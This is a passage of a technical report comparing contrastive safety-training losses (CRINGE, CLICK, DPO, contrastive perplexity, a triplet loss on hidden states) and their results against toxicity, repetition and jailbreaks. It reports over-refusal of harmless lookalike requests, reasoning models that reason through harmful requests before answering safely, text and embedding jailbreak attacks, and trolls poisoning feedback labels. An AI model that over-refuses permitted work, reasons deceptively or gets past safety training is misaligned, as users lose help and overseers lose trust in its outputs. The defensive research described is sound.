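The reference margin is the same pair's margin under the reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the model from just before this training. One can also write the loss as log(1 + exp(β × (reference margin − margin))). This is the contrastive token loss with a single negative, except that an answer's score is β × log(p/p_ref) instead of a logit. If the answers are one token long, β is 1, and the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the two losses are identical, and both are 1.31 for "friend" against "loser".

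DPO is therefore a contrastive objective in the sense that its loss depends only on how far one answer scores above another. The scores include β and a reference model because DPO was derived from reward learning. This origin also gives the loss an interpretation, since the trained model is also a reward model whose reward for an answer is that answer's score.

The gradient shows how DPO eases off. It pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the harmful one's down, each with a strength of

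β × σ(β × (reference margin − margin))

At the start the two margins are equal, so the sigmoid is one half. With β at 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the push is 0.05. Once the margin has grown by 30, the push has shrunk to about 0.005, and it never reaches zero.

A larger β makes the push stronger at first, but the push fades sooner as the margin grows. "Direct Preference Optimization" used a β of 0.5 for summarization. With that value, the push starts five times as strong as with 0.1, but after the margin has grown by 10, it is an eighth as strong as with 0.1. In the derivation, β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a high value keeps the trained model close to its starting point.

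DPO rewards improvement over the reference model rather than a particular margin. Suppose a harmful answer starts out much more likely than the preferred one, with a margin of −20, and training raises the margin to −5. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.20 and the push drops by nearly two-thirds, yet the harmful answer is still about 150 times as likely as the preferred one. CLICK would keep pushing this pair at full strength. A pair that starts with a margin of +20 gets the same initial push from DPO as any other pair, while CLICK's contrast would not push it at all.

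The loss also does not depend on the absolute level of the two probabilities. If both answers become ten times less likely, the margin and the loss stay the same, so the formula does not guarantee that the preferred answer becomes more probable.

### Contrastive perplexity: matched sets of paraphrases

In *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation*, Klein and Nabi (2025) want a model to discuss sensitive subjects politely instead of avoiding them. In one of their examples, "That's a stupid plan" becomes "Let's rethink this plan". The two sentences make much the same point, and the harm lies in the phrasing.

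To build the training data, Klein and Nabi gave an uncensored chatbot sentences from a public safety dataset. For each sentence, they asked for a set of neutral paraphrases and, separately, a set of very toxic ones. Five of each worked well, as did two or three neutral paraphrases with seven or eight toxic ones. The toxic paraphrases are hard negatives because they share the meaning and much of the form of the neutral ones. The method requires no human ranking, but it depends on a chatbot that will produce abusive text.

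The loss compares the perplexities of sentences, which already allow for differences in length. The program averages the perplexities of the neutral set to get a target c, and it gives each paraphrase a closeness of exp(−|perplexity − c|). The loss is

loss = −log(N / (N + α × T))

where N is the total closeness of the neutral paraphrases and T that of the toxic ones. Klein and Nabi set α to 1.0 or 1.1.

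Suppose two neutral paraphrases have perplexities of 8 and 10, so c is 9, and two toxic ones have perplexities of 9.5 and 14. With α at 1, N is 0.74, T is 0.61 and the loss is 0.61. Almost all of T comes from the toxic sentence at 9.5. If training raises that sentence's perplexity to 12, the loss falls to 0.07. The sentence at 14 is already so far from c that it has almost no effect on the loss, so training barely pushes it further away.

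The formula rewards distance from c in either direction, so it does not quite match the aim Klein and Nabi describe, which is to lower the perplexity of neutral text and raise that of toxic text. Moving the toxic sentence from 9.5 to 6 would also reduce the loss to 0.07, but it would make the sentence more likely. Training therefore pushes the perplexity of a toxic paraphrase down if it starts below c. This was probably uncommon, because toxic text tends to start out less likely. The original Mistral 7B, one of the models they trained, had a perplexity of 5.0 on toxic validation sentences and 3.0 on non-toxic ones. The problem becomes more common if a developer makes the negatives hard, with perplexities close to those of the neutral sentences.

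The printed formula also divides every closeness score by a temperature τ. Because τ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, it cancels and cannot affect training. Klein and Nabi still searched over six values of τ, which suggests that their code uses it in some other way.

### What each method needs

| Method | Training data | Likelihood term on good answers | Reference model | When the push on the harmful answer eases |
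|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLICK | Good text, plus the model's own continuations with a classifier's labels | Yes, always on | No | Stops at a margin of γ |
| Pairwise Cringe | Preferred and rejected answers to the same prompt | Yes, but behind the gate | No | Fades as the margin rises past b |
| DPO | Preferred and rejected answers to the same prompt | No | Yes | Fades as the margin rises above the reference margin |
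| Contrastive perplexity | Sets of neutral and toxic paraphrases | No | No | Fades a few units of perplexity away from the neutral average |

The likelihood term matters because the margin between a good and a bad answer can widen while both become less likely. CLICK and Pairwise Cringe counter this by training directly on good answers. In Pairwise Cringe, however, the gate also multiplies this term, so training on the good answer weakens along with training against the bad one. Xu and colleagues also used no penalty for moving away from the starting model and reported no degradation.

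Models often undergo likelihood training before DPO. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that generated the answers as the reference. If that model is unavailable, they first train a model on the preferred answers alone and use it as both the starting point and the reference. Using a reference model adds computation because DPO requires its log-probabilities for every pair.

People do not have to rank all the pairs used in training. In their second round, Xu and colleagues had the model write four answers to each new prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst as a pair. They applied the same procedure to DPO and called the result Iterative DPO. Iterative DPO needs the separate reward model that DPO was designed to avoid, but it lets the model train on its own current mistakes.

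### Pairwise contrast in released models

Developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 document the use of DPO and its variants in several released models. The Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (2025) calls preference tuning "a stage of contrastive learning". The developers train their reasoning models by fine-tuning on worked examples, then with DPO, then with reinforcement learning. Further fine-tuning on answers from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B, had made their model worse, but the same answers became useful when the developers paired them with much poorer ones and trained on the contrast. They call this approach delta learning, on the theory that the difference between the two answers matters more than the quality of either.

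Most of this training had little to do with harm. The DPO data included nearly 12,000 safety prompts and many more on mathematics, programming, science and general conversation. For the 32-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the score on a programming test from 75.8 to 81.9, but the safety score only from 64.8 to 65.3. Reinforcement learning then raised the safety score to 68.8, and a longer run, released as Olmo 3.1, reached 83.6. DPO also made the model slightly worse at following precise instructions, which reinforcement learning corrected. The developers found that reinforcement learning achieved more after DPO than directly after fine-tuning.

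AMD followed a similar sequence for a 16-billion-parameter model that it trained from scratch, as Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*. The model is a mixture of experts. In most of its layers, a router sends each token to six of 64 small subnetworks, called experts. Earlier stages of training adjusted the router to spread tokens evenly across the experts. The developers switched off these adjustments during DPO to limit changes in which experts process a token. DPO compares the probabilities of two answers, and such changes can alter both probabilities for reasons unrelated to which answer is better.

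Mistral AI used an online version of DPO for both the instruction-following and the reasoning models in *Ministral 3* (2026). The model being trained writes two answers to each prompt, and a separate model estimates the probability that each is the better one. The loss then weights the two possible rankings by these probabilities. If the estimate is 70% to 30%, a two-sided loss of the usual form is lowest when β × (margin − reference margin) equals log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The loss therefore stops pushing the answers apart at a definite point, as in CLICK, but here that point depends on how clear the preference is. The developers also count any answer that gets stuck in a loop as the worse one, which addresses repetition, the problem that the first losses in this family targeted. The developers report that the online version matched human preferences significantly better than DPO on a fixed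 set of pairs.

The clearest recent case of DPO for safety is in Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), which describes further training of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The company first fine-tuned the model on dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts, then added synthetic reasoning examples and DPO. It tested the model on 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless ones that resemble them. With the model's reasoning mode on, fine-tuning lowered the risk score from 25.8 to 20.8 without adding refusals. The later stages lowered it to 15.3, but over the whole process the over-refusal score rose from 8.0% to 12.5%. Scale AI doesn't report separate figures for DPO, so it is unclear how much of either change came from the contrast. The company used reinforcement learning instead for another risk, requests to profile people by traits such as religion.

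All of these models have open weights. Liu and colleagues point out that the training methods behind leading proprietary models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, remain opaque, so outsiders can't tell how much those methods rely on pairwise contrast.

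## How were the models trained, and how much more controllable did they become?

Between 2022 and 2025, researchers tested these losses on toxicity, contradiction, repetition and general helpfulness. The gains on their own tests were often large, but they were not due to the losses alone. The best results usually came from models that were also trained on newly labelled examples of their own output.

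### Training in rounds

Adolphs and colleagues started from BlenderBot, a 400-million-parameter chatbot trained on Reddit threads. People online often answer an insult with another insult, and the chatbot had learned to do the same.

The examples of safe and unsafe text came from three public datasets. WikiToxic contains comments by Wikipedia editors, with human labels for toxicity. The other two contain messages that crowdworkers wrote to slip past a safety classifier, and conversations in which they tried to provoke chatbots into unsafe replies. Training then went as follows:

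1. Fine-tune the chatbot until it stops improving, using cross-entropy on the safe examples and the CRINGE loss on the unsafe ones.
2. Have the new model write replies to the training prompts.
3. Label each reply safe or unsafe with a classifier.
4. Add the labelled replies to the training data and train again.

Adolphs and colleagues trained the model for two rounds, then gave it toxic comments from WikiToxic that it had not seen and counted the replies that the classifier judged safe. They also measured F1, the word overlap with human replies, on a dataset of small talk between strangers.

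| Model | Safe according to the classifier | Safe according to Perspective API | F1 in small talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated BlenderBot | 59.4% | 77.2% | 15.9 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 93.8% | 16.5 |
| DIRECTOR | 95.2% | 100.0% | 16.4 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 97.5% | 16.5 |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 99.9% | 99.9% | 16.6 |

DIRECTOR, a rival method, adds a second output to the model that rates each candidate token as the model writes. After one round, CRINGE performed about as well as DIRECTOR and much better than unlikelihood. The second round cut the share of unsafe replies from 5.5% to 0.1%, and F1 stayed slightly above the untreated chatbot's.

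The final comparison is uneven because Adolphs and colleagues report no second round for the other methods, although unlikelihood could also have trained on newly labelled replies. The fairer comparison between the two losses is 94.5% against 86.7%.

### One classifier for training and testing

The second round also used labels from the classifier that scored the final test. Suppose this classifier wrongly treated any reply containing an apology as safe. Apologetic replies would then enter the training data as good examples, the model would apologize more often, and its score would rise whether or not it had become safer. The paper shows three CRINGE replies to toxic prompts, and all three begin with "I'm sorry". These replies are harmless, but training on labels from a classifier that favored apologies could produce the same uniformity.

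Perspective API, which was not used in training, also rated nearly all of the two-round model's replies as safe, so the improvement is not just due to the first classifier's quirks. The advantage over DIRECTOR is less certain. DIRECTOR scored 100.0% on the test prompts but 97.7% on a separate validation set, where CRINGE scored 99.6%.

Perspective API also detected fewer problems in the untreated chatbot's replies. It may be less likely to flag replies that endorse abuse in clean language. For example, the chatbot answered one obscene message with "that's exactly what I was going to say", which is offensive only in context.

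The same overlap affects CLICK, the method that widens the margin between whole replies up to a fixed target. Zheng and colleagues trained a classifier on the dataset of provoked chatbots, then used it both to label CLICK's training pairs and to measure the toxicity of the result. The classifier was 82% accurate on test data. As a check, they asked people to compare replies to 100 prompts. The raters found CLICK's replies less toxic than those of each competing method and about equally fluent.

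A second CLICK experiment gives some idea of how much a method's score can rise when the same classifier labels its training data and judges its output. Zheng and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue text in a positive tone, then gave it negative openings. According to the classifier that had also labelled the training pairs, CLICK succeeded 86% of the time and DExperts, a rival that steers the model with two helper models, 36%. If those rates were right and the outcomes independent, only CLICK would succeed on about 55% of openings and only DExperts on about 5%. Human raters found CLICK's text more positive in 46% of comparisons and DExperts' in 20%. These figures are not strictly comparable with the classifier's, since a rater can prefer one text even when both are positive. Still, the raters found a clear advantage for CLICK, though probably a smaller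 one than the classifier's results implied.

### Repetition, which a program can count

Repetition is easier to grade because measuring it doesn't require a classifier. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles with cross-entropy plus the contrastive token loss. At each position, they used the previous 60 tokens as negatives. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and had it write the next 100 by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

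Contrastive training cut the share of repeated four-token sequences from 50.9% to 0.8%, slightly below the 1.1% in human text. Unlikelihood training on single tokens reduced it to 33.9%, and a stronger version that also penalizes repeated sequences in the model's own continuations reduced it to 14.4%. The contrastive model also used a wider vocabulary than the human passages, with 22,832 different tokens compared with 19,034. Its perplexity rose only slightly on long passages but more than doubled on short ones.

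Reducing repetition did not bring the model's writing up to human quality. Crowdworkers compared continuations of 100 passages, after Jiang and colleagues had removed pairs in which either text was very repetitive. The contrastive model beat the stronger unlikelihood model in 48% of comparisons and lost in 43%, a difference that was not statistically significant. It beat human text in 27% of comparisons and lost in 67%. Its text could also contain factual errors, such as a sample continuation in which Henry VIII grants permission for a construction project in the year 758.

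Contrasts between whole answers also reduce repetition. CLICK lowered the share of repeated three-token sequences in the smallest GPT-2's output from 65% to 7%, but perplexity rose from 24.2 to 31.8. Xu and colleagues had a medium-sized GPT-2 complete the same passages with and without a rule that blocks repeats. They collected 49,285 pairs in which the unblocked version repeated itself. Training on these pairs with either Pairwise Cringe or DPO reduced the number of repeated three-token sequences per reply from 15.2 to nearly the human level of 0.9. The choice between these two losses made little difference when the pairs were clear and the measure was exact.

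### Contradictions and open conversation

Adolphs and colleagues also used CRINGE to make chatbots contradict themselves less. They used dialogues in which people had marked replies as contradictory or consistent. A classifier judged 79.3% of the baseline model's replies consistent. That rose to 95.3% after one round of CRINGE and 96.5% after two, compared with 92.3% for unlikelihood and 94.7% for DIRECTOR. F1 in small talk rose from 18.0 to 18.4.

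Some of this consistency may come from saying little and changing the subject, which avoids contradictions but makes for poor conversation. In one example, the model plays a tourist who can't wait to gamble in Las Vegas, and a friend warns against gambling too much. The chatbot without CRINGE training contradicts itself by replying that it doesn't gamble much. The CRINGE model agrees vaguely and asks what the friend likes to do in their free time.

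The last CRINGE experiment used BlenderBot 2, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters that can search the web. The training data contained about 22,000 conversations in which users had marked each of the chatbot's replies as good or bad. The test measured F1 against replies written by people:

| Model | Topics seen in training | New topics | Average over all test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated BlenderBot 2 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 14.9 |
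| Unlikelihood | 16.8 | 18.5 | 17.5 |
| CRINGE, one round | 17.5 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 18.0 | 17.8 | 17.8 |

The second round helped on familiar topics but hurt on new ones, so the average did not change. Perplexity on the new topics also worsened, from 9.6 to 11.6. Adolphs and colleagues suspect that the model overfit, learning the particulars of its training conversations too closely. Users of a deployed chatbot constantly bring up new topics, so a developer who tested only on familiar ones would overestimate the benefit of further rounds.

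### Is it the loss or the fresh examples?

When another laboratory tried CRINGE, it barely worked. Zheng and colleagues used it as a baseline for CLICK, on essentially the same small BlenderBot. They gave each model a prompt 25 times and measured the probability that at least one reply was toxic:

| Training | Probability of a toxic reply in 25 attempts |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless replies only | 0.450 |
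| Unlikelihood | 0.453 |
| CRINGE | 0.437 |
| DIRECTOR | 0.164 |
| CLICK | 0.084 |
| CLICK, with a second round | 0.056 |

These figures conflict less with the earlier ones than they appear to, because this test is much harsher. If each reply independently had a 94.5% chance of being safe, a model would produce at least one toxic reply in 25 attempts for 76% of prompts. But the harsher test cannot explain why CRINGE did no better here than ordinary fine-tuning on harmless replies.

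The settings may partly explain this. Zheng and colleagues gave the CRINGE term a weight of 0.2, whereas Adolphs and colleagues tried weights between 0.5 and 5. Zheng and colleagues also do not describe a second round of training for CRINGE.

The training data probably mattered more. For each prompt, CLICK trained on up to five pairs of the model's own toxic and harmless replies. CRINGE and unlikelihood appear to have learned from the toxic replies in the dataset, which other chatbots had written, so the experiment compared different examples as well as different losses. The choice of pairs also mattered. With the loss unchanged, pairing each toxic reply with a random harmless one gave a toxicity of 0.105. Pairing it with the least likely harmless one gave 0.200, more than twice the result of the usual rule.

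The Pairwise Cringe experiments separate the two influences better, because Xu and colleagues gave DPO a second round too. They worked with AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for following general instructions, and a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 10,000 demonstrations, the model trained on 10,000 pairs ranked by people. The second round added pairs of the model's own answers to 20,000 further instructions. Finally, a language model acting as judge compared its answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, Davinci-003. The win rates were:

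| Loss | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original CRINGE | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| DPO | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| Pairwise Cringe | 52.0% | 54.7% |

After equal rounds of training, Pairwise Cringe's win rate is higher than DPO's by 1.8 percentage points after the first round and 1.1 after the second. The figures often compared, 54.7% for Pairwise Cringe and 50.2% for DPO, are from two rounds and one round respectively. A second round raised either method's win rate by more than the gap between the methods. With 805 instructions, the standard error of a single win rate near 50% is also about 1.8 points. Xu and colleagues reduced the noise in the comparison by averaging three runs and using the same instructions for every model, but the lead over iterative DPO is still small.

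Both losses beat fine-tuning on demonstrations alone, which won 36.7% of comparisons. They also beat the original CRINGE loss, which treats every preferred answer as good and every rejected one as bad, even though many rejected answers may be acceptable. These win rates measure how often the judge preferred the model's answers to ordinary requests, not how safe the model is.

### Toxic paraphrases and 7-billion-parameter models

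The toxicity results for CRINGE and CLICK come from chatbots with about 400 million parameters. Klein and Nabi tested contrastive perplexity, which separates neutral paraphrases of a sentence from toxic ones, on three models with about 7 billion parameters each. Training one of them took about an hour and a half on a single graphics processor.

For the test, each model continued toxic and racist statements, and a classifier called HateBERT judged the continuations. HateBERT had not labelled the training data, so this experiment avoids the shared-classifier problem. The training and test sentences did come from the same public dataset, however. Klein and Nabi also measured how close each continuation was in meaning to its prompt, on a scale where identical texts score 1:

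| Model | Toxic before | Toxic after | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 58.9% | 36.6% | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Llama 2 7B | 76.9% | 11.4% | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | 33.1% | 4.3% | 0.48 | 0.40 |

Very high similarity usually means the model is copying the prompt, and Klein and Nabi associate values of 0.3 or below with degenerate text. By that standard, Llama 2's reduction in toxicity is the largest but the least convincing, because the model went from repeating toxic prompts to writing text that had little to do with them. Mistral's result is better evidence, because the model's toxicity fell by nearly 29 points while its similarity changed little.

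Klein and Nabi removed parts of the loss and found that the contrast needs both sides. When they trained Mistral only to make the neutral sentences more likely, its toxicity rose from 33.1% to 65.1%, because it copied the prompts more. When they trained it only to make the toxic sentences less likely, its toxicity fell to zero, the best possible score, but the model was useless because it wrote only strings of single characters.

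They also trained Mistral with DPO, which left 7.35% of continuations toxic, compared with 4.34% for contrastive perplexity. The standard deviation across training runs was about 3 percentage points for DPO and 1 for contrastive perplexity, so the difference could be partly due to chance. Reinforcement learning with a hate-speech classifier as the reward did worse, leaving 13.9% toxic.

The side effects on Mistral were small. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 71% to 68%, and on school mathematics from 35% to 34%. Perplexity rose from 5.0 to 7.9 on toxic sentences, as intended, but also from 3.0 to 3.6 on harmless ones.

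All the toxicity figures come from text the models wrote at a temperature of 0.1, where a model nearly always picks its most likely token, so they measure the model's usual continuation. Zheng and colleagues' test with 25 random attempts is better at finding toxic replies that a model produces only occasionally.

These experiments tested even the larger models only on whether they would answer abuse with abuse. Since then, the contrastive training of released models has covered much more, and Scale AI's tests of Nemotron could also detect over-refusal, which the toxicity tests could not.

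### CRINGE in a public chatbot

The largest trial of CRINGE used conversations with the public. In August 2022, Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, to adults in the United States, who could give each reply a thumbs up or down. The project collected more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. Xu, Ju and colleagues used this data to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x, described in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023).

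Few replies had received feedback, so the team first trained a reward model to predict whether people would call a reply good or bad. It learned from users' reactions, several safety datasets, and about 23,000 ratings by crowdworkers. The reward model then labelled the chatbot's past replies. The team trained BlenderBot 3x on the good ones with cross-entropy and on the bad ones with CRINGE, over three rounds.

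Crowdworkers judged replies in 213 conversations that the reward model had not trained on. They rated 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's replies as good. For its successor, the figure was 88.7% after the first round, 90.9% after the second and 94.4% after the third. Nonsensical replies fell from 4.6% to 2.5% and inappropriate ones from 1.3% to 0.4%. The team also improved its labels between rounds, for example by adding rules to catch repeated phrases, so repeating the same procedure does not explain the whole gain.

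This is stronger evidence than a classifier's score because people did the grading. But the preceding messages in these conversations were safe, so while the result shows that BlenderBot 3x was a better conversation partner, it provides little evidence about how the chatbot handled abuse.

Smaller trials with a 3-billion-parameter version suggest that CRINGE contributed only part of the improvement. Training on the good replies alone raised the reward model's approval from 83.3% to 90.3%. Adding the bad replies with CRINGE raised approval only to 90.4%, but it had a larger effect on word overlap with expert-written replies, raising F1 from 16.6 to 17.5. A second round raised approval to 94.5%, though the reward model was again scoring a model trained on its own labels.

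The team also tested the small version in hostile conversations, and here CRINGE on its own failed. The table gives the share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations, according to a safety classifier, and the reward model's approval of replies in general:

| Training of the 3-billion-parameter model | Safe replies | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot 3 | 64.2% | 83.3% |
| CRINGE with good and bad labels | 59.8% | 90.4% |
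| The same, plus unsafe replies as negatives | 64.8% | 71.3% |
| The same, plus one stock deflection as a positive | 99.4% | 39.7% |
| The same, plus varied deflections as positives and negatives | 99.6% | 90.4% |

Each of the last three rows adds something to the training in the second row. Using known unsafe replies as negatives barely made the model safer than the original chatbot and often made it incoherent. Xu, Ju and colleagues suggest that the model had too few examples of what to say about sensitive subjects. CRINGE's substitute tokens help little here because they come from the same model.

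The team had more success with a stock reply that calls the subject sensitive and proposes another. They first used ordinary training on good examples to teach the model to give one such reply to messages that had drawn unsafe replies. This made the model safe, but it used the deflection everywhere. To fix this, the team varied the wording, named the topic in the reply, and used CRINGE to train the model on similar deflections as negative examples in harmless conversations.

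The classifier that scored these replies for safety had also picked out the unsafe ones for training, a weakness shared by the first CRINGE results. Even so, the figures conflict strikingly with those results, in which Adolphs and colleagues reported almost perfect safety from the same loss. However, their training data included many examples of safe replies, and their prompts were single toxic comments rather than long hostile conversations.

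### Wrong labels and false feedback

All these methods depend on someone or something telling good text from bad. BlenderBot 3's users were often unreliable judges. Xu, Ju and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate messages that users had already rated. The crowdworkers approved of 90% of the messages users had liked, but also 46% of those users had marked inappropriate and 53% of those marked nonsensical. Across all the reasons users gave, weighted by frequency, the crowdworkers approved of almost half of the disliked messages. A loss that treats every disliked message as bad would therefore train the chatbot to avoid many good replies.

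Even so, the dislikes carried some information, since crowdworkers approved of 82.5% of the messages without feedback. Training the 3-billion-parameter model directly on the users' reactions raised the share of replies that the reward model rated as good only from 83.3% to 85.1%, and F1 fell. That share rose to 89.5% when a reward model first learned from the same reactions and then relabelled all the replies. A reward model can average out some individual mistakes, but it will reproduce any mistake that most users share.

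Label quality mattered more than quantity. A reward model trained on 94,000 user reactions matched crowdworkers' unanimous verdicts 80.7% of the time, while one trained on 23,000 crowdworker ratings matched them 88.8% of the time. Combining the two datasets, after removing the least reliable users, raised this only to 89.2%.

Deliberately false feedback is harder to average out. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) simulated "trolls" who give a safety classifier the wrong labels. With only honest labels, the classifier's error rate was 4%. When half the people were trolls who swapped safe and unsafe, it rose to 31%. Trolls who gave false labels in only one direction, such as always marking unsafe text as safe, raised it to about 21%.

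Removing every troll lowered the error to 8%, but not back to 4%, because it also removed half of the data. A real filter could do no better in this simulation, since it has to guess who is lying. One approach, used in BlenderBot 3x, is to train a model on part of the feedback and discard users who disagree with it too often. This works only if most people are honest, and it can also remove honest users with unusual opinions.

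Many people who insulted BlenderBot 3 still rated its replies fairly. A classifier put about a quarter of the conversations in the study in an adversarial group because more than 5% of their messages were offensive. Crowdworkers approved of 81% of the replies that users in this group had liked, compared with 92% in the other conversations. For the final training, the team still threw out good-labelled examples from users who had written unsafe messages, which protected the model from trolls but also removed some honest feedback.

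## What changes when the contrast is made inside the model or only while it writes?

Token-level losses and DPO both contrast a model's possible outputs. Some researchers instead train the model to process harmful and harmless text differently internally. Others leave the trained model unchanged and subtract the scores of a harmful alternative each time the program picks a token.

### Why work on hidden states?

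A model has a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the hidden state it receives and passes on the result. The model computes its logits from the last hidden state. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers.

The case for intervening earlier is that a user can put the same harmful request in many forms, for example by translating it or scattering capital letters through it. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* that the hidden states represent the same concept whatever the format, so a defence that acts on those states should cover variants missing from the training data.

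Their method builds on a 2024 defence called circuit breakers, which keeps the hidden states of harmless text close to where they were and turns those of harmful text away from their original direction. The model is meant to respond to harmful requests with nonsense instead of a useful answer. A later variant, RepBend, pushes harmful hidden states away by distance instead of direction. Distance has no upper limit, so the push never ends by itself, and developers have to stop the training at the right moment. Neither method explicitly pushes harmful and harmless hidden states away from each other.

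### The triplet loss

Simko and colleagues replaced these losses with the triplet loss, which researchers first used for recognizing faces. It compares three items: an anchor (a photo of someone), a positive (another photo of the same person) and a negative (a photo of somebody else). The formula is

loss = max(0, distance from anchor to positive − distance from anchor to negative + m)

The loss is zero once the negative is at least m farther from the anchor than the positive is. As in CLICK, training therefore stops widening this gap once it reaches a fixed size, which avoids RepBend's problem.

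The defence uses one triplet for harmful text and another for harmless text:

| Anchor | Positive | Negative | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hidden state of a harmful text | Average new hidden state of the harmful texts in the batch | Hidden state of the same text in the original model | 1,500 |
| New hidden state of a harmless text | Hidden state of the same text in the original model | Average new hidden state of the harmful texts in the batch | 500 |

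Suppose the new hidden state of a harmful text is 400 units from the harmful average and 900 from its old position. The loss is 400 − 900 + 1,500 = 1,000. If training changes the distances to 200 and 1,800, the sum is −100, so the loss is zero and no longer moves the hidden state. A third term in the full objective penalizes changes in the next-token probabilities for harmless text.

Here, the "positive" for a harmful text is the average representation of other harmful texts, not a harmless example, so training pulls the representations of harmful texts into one cluster. Simko and colleagues expect this to prevent detailed answers and encourage uniform replies, such as refusals. But the loss doesn't specify a refusal, whereas a DPO pair can include one as the preferred answer.

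The training data consisted of 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless examples, each a prompt with a response. Chatbots already refuse most plainly harmful requests, so the hidden states from such requests may contain little information about what happens when a model complies. To generate hard negatives, Simko and colleagues therefore inserted a small module between two layers of the network and trained it to make harmful responses more likely. About 30% of the harmful hidden states came from the model with this module switched on. They regularly moved the module to another layer and retrained it, so that the defence was trained against a changing attack.

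### How well the defence held up

The tests used two kinds of attack. Text attacks search automatically for wording that gets past a model's safety training. Embedding attacks alter the numbers that represent the prompt, which is possible only for someone who runs the model on their own computer. Two classifiers, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, decided whether an attack on Llama 3 8B had succeeded:

| Defence | Text attack (HarmBench) | Embedding attack (HarmBench) | Embedding attack (StrongREJECT) |
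|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 100.0% | 90.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 13.8% | 90.2% | 29.3% |
| RepBend | 11.3% | 73.2% | 39.0% |
| Triplet loss | 0.0% | 65.9% | 12.2% |
| Triplet loss with hard negatives | 3.8% | 75.6% | 4.9% |

Simko and colleagues summarize the result as a reduction from 29% to 5%, where 29% is the figure for circuit breakers. The figure for the undefended model is 90%.

The benefit of the hard negatives is less clear. They lowered the number of successful embedding attacks out of 41 from five to two when StrongREJECT was used to score the responses, but raised it from 27 to 31 when HarmBench was used. Simko and colleagues explain that HarmBench tends to score a response by its opening words, even if the rest is gibberish. StrongREJECT is therefore probably the better guide to real harm, but its result rests on a difference of only three attacks.

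One experiment removed the term in the loss that pushes harmless text away from the harmful cluster. Three embedding attacks then succeeded instead of five, as scored by StrongREJECT, but a text attack that had always failed now succeeded 1.4% of the time. Most of the improvement over the older defences may therefore come from the fixed target rather than from separating the two classes.

The evidence on unfamiliar formats is more favourable. Simko and colleagues translated harmful examples into five languages and varied their capitalization, then measured how far the defence moved each variant's hidden states. The hidden states of the least affected variant moved 80% as far as those of the original on average, compared with 63% for the least affected variant under circuit breakers.

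Llama's general abilities barely changed after training with the triplet loss and hard negatives. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 75.4% to 74.9%, whereas RepBend reduced it to 49.1%. Mistral 7B was harder to protect, and the triplet loss only slightly outperformed circuit breakers on that model.

Moving hidden states doesn't necessarily erase what they encode. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) could still detect traces of earlier harmful training inside safety-trained models.

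Some models that write out their reasoning before answering reason their way through a harmful request and then give a safe answer. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares the hidden states for 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The two groups were only weakly separated just before the reasoning began, but clearly separated just before the final answer, which could explain why the answer is safe when the reasoning is not. The comparison shows the final layer in two dimensions, so it could miss differences in other dimensions or earlier layers. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (2026) uses a contrast between hidden states to target this unsafe reasoning.

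### Over-refusal and the misplaced boundary

The general tests of the triplet defence covered subjects such as mathematics and science, so they would not show whether the model had started rejecting harmless requests that look harmful. Simko and colleagues acknowledge that their model may write nonsense if it mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one.

Over-refusal is the more familiar form of this mistake. Safety training in effect draws a boundary between requests the model answers and requests it refuses. If the boundary is in the wrong place, the model refuses "What steps should I take to eliminate jobs at my company?" just as it would refuse a request for help with murder.

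In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens during ordinary safety tuning. They trained three models on 20,000 everyday instructions with answers and 1,000 toxic requests with refusals. The two larger models handled over 90% of toxic requests safely, but all three also rejected more than 20% of harmless requests that resembled toxic ones. In the smallest model, the probability of a refusal rose to about 10% in the early and middle stages of training even for ordinary prompts, such as a question about how hurricanes form.

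A training step on one prompt can also change how the model responds to others. Each prompt has a gradient, which describes how the model's output for that prompt responds to changes in the weights. The more two prompts' gradients overlap, the more a refusal learned for one carries over to the other.

In a model with only two weights, the gradient of the refusal logit might be (3, 1) for a toxic request and (3, −1) for its lookalike. A step of 0.1 along the toxic request's gradient changes the weights by (0.3, 0.1). This raises the refusal logit by 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.0 for the toxic request and by 0.3 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 for the lookalike, which is four-fifths as much. If the lookalike's gradient were (1, −2) instead, its refusal logit would rise by only 0.1.

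Lu and colleagues measured this overlap in a real model. It was high between toxic requests and lookalikes, and it stayed high throughout ordinary safety tuning.

### Separating the lookalikes first

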